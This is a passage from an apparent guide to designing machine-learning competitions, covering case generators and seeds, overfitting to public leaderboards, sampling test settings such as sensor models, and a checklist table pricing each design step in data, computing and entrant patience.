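If the organizer publishes a program that generates cases, a submission cap no longer limits how much feedback entrants can get. Tests on generated cases are as harmless to the hidden set as other local tests, and they help honest entrants notice their own overfitting. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, the AIcrowd contestant skibidi toilet (2026) compared a public leaderboard score of $8.55\times10^{-8}$ in the neural-network contest with an expected score of $1.068\times10^{-7}$, based on 100 new networks. Lower is better, so the public score was about 20% too good. Some of this gap may be chance, because there were few public networks.

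If the generator's seed has too few possible values, an entrant can work out the secret cases without a leak. Suppose the organizer picks a seed between 1 and 10,000 for the 5,000 public cases. An entrant can generate all 10,000 possible sets and store the answers, which take up about 6 megabytes at one bit per label. The submitted program would then identify its set from the first few inputs and look up the remaining answers. The same method would work on the final if its seed came from the same range.

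A long random seed prevents this, and the organizer should draw a new one for the final after teams have named their finalists. A generator also allows a larger final. With 150,000 new cases instead of 15,000, the margin for 2,000 finalists falls from 1.9 points to 0.6. If each program needs a hundredth of a second per case, the larger final takes about 830 hours of processor time instead of 83.

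Producing the correct answers can take more computation than producing the test cases. AIcrowd calculated the reference answers for its practice networks by running each network on a billion random inputs. For a network with eight layers of 256 units, that takes about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. Unlimited practice also favors entrants who can pay for computing. In the language-model contest described earlier, OpenAI reduced this advantage with $1 million of computing sponsored by Runpod, a cloud company.

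### Test settings that entrants can guess

The last change is the hardest to notice from the scores. Suppose the cases are sensor recordings, and all 20,000 come from ten common sensor models that any entrant could list. A team can tune its program to those ten and neglect the others. Because the private cases come from the same ten, the public and private scores agree. The guarantees in the first table still hold, but only for those ten models. If the organizer promised a program that works with any sensor, both scores are too high as estimates of how well it does that.

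The private split fails here because it divides the cases without adding new settings. Gallego's programs for graphics chips, described earlier, failed on held-out settings in much the same way. The organizer can instead draw the settings at random from the full range the contest is meant to cover. For example, the organizer could spread the 15,000 private cases over 300 sensor models, with 50 recordings from each, and use different models in the public set.

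This makes failures much easier to find. If a program does badly with 10% of all sensor models, there is a 35% chance that a random sample of ten models would include none of them. A random sample of 300 would include about 30. The scores also measure performance on all sensors more precisely. If a program's accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, this variation alone gives an average over ten models a standard error of 1.6 points. With 300 models, the standard error is 0.3 points. The number of cases hasn't changed, but recordings from 300 sensors are harder to collect than from ten.

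### A checklist for the designer

The prices below assume 1,000 teams and a hundredth of a second of processor time per case. If programs were much slower, cost alone would force a low cap on submissions. For example, if every program ran as long as Frieder's puzzle program was allowed to, 100 submissions from each of 1,000 teams would take up to 4.8 million processor-hours, while 2,000 finalists would take up to 96,000.

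The order matters because later steps can't repair mistakes in earlier ones. An organizer who needs to save money or preserve goodwill should relax step 5 before steps 1 or 6. Teams also need some notice before step 6. AIcrowd planned to let teams start selecting their finalists one week before the second-phase deadline and to notify them by email.

| Step | Price in data | Price in computing | Price in entrants' patience |
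|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw cases from the full range of settings, keep related cases together, and lock away 15,000 for the final. | Three quarters of the hidden cases, which give no feedback during the contest | None until the final | Entrants can't train on these cases |
| 2. Publish practice cases and a scoring program. | A few thousand extra labeled cases, or a generator | Entrants pay for their own tests | None; this makes the later limits easier to accept |
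| 3. Check identities before the first submission and freeze teams about two weeks before the end. | None | Very little, but a lot of staff time | Paperwork, and no late team mergers |
| 4. Set a total number of submissions per team. | None | Up to 1,400 hours for 100 per team, or 139,000 for 10,000 | Fewer chances to test ideas on the hidden set |
| 5. Report one total score if the cap is about 100. If it is in the thousands, report only improvements and stop after seven. | None | None | Small with scores; high with one-bit answers, because teams can't see how far behind they are |
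| 6. Take two finalists per team and run them once on the private cases. | None beyond step 1 | 83 hours | A wait for the results, and regret over entries not chosen |
| 7. Publish the final scores and replace the private set. | 15,000 new cases for the next contest | New reference answers, if the cases need them | Old and new results are harder to compare |
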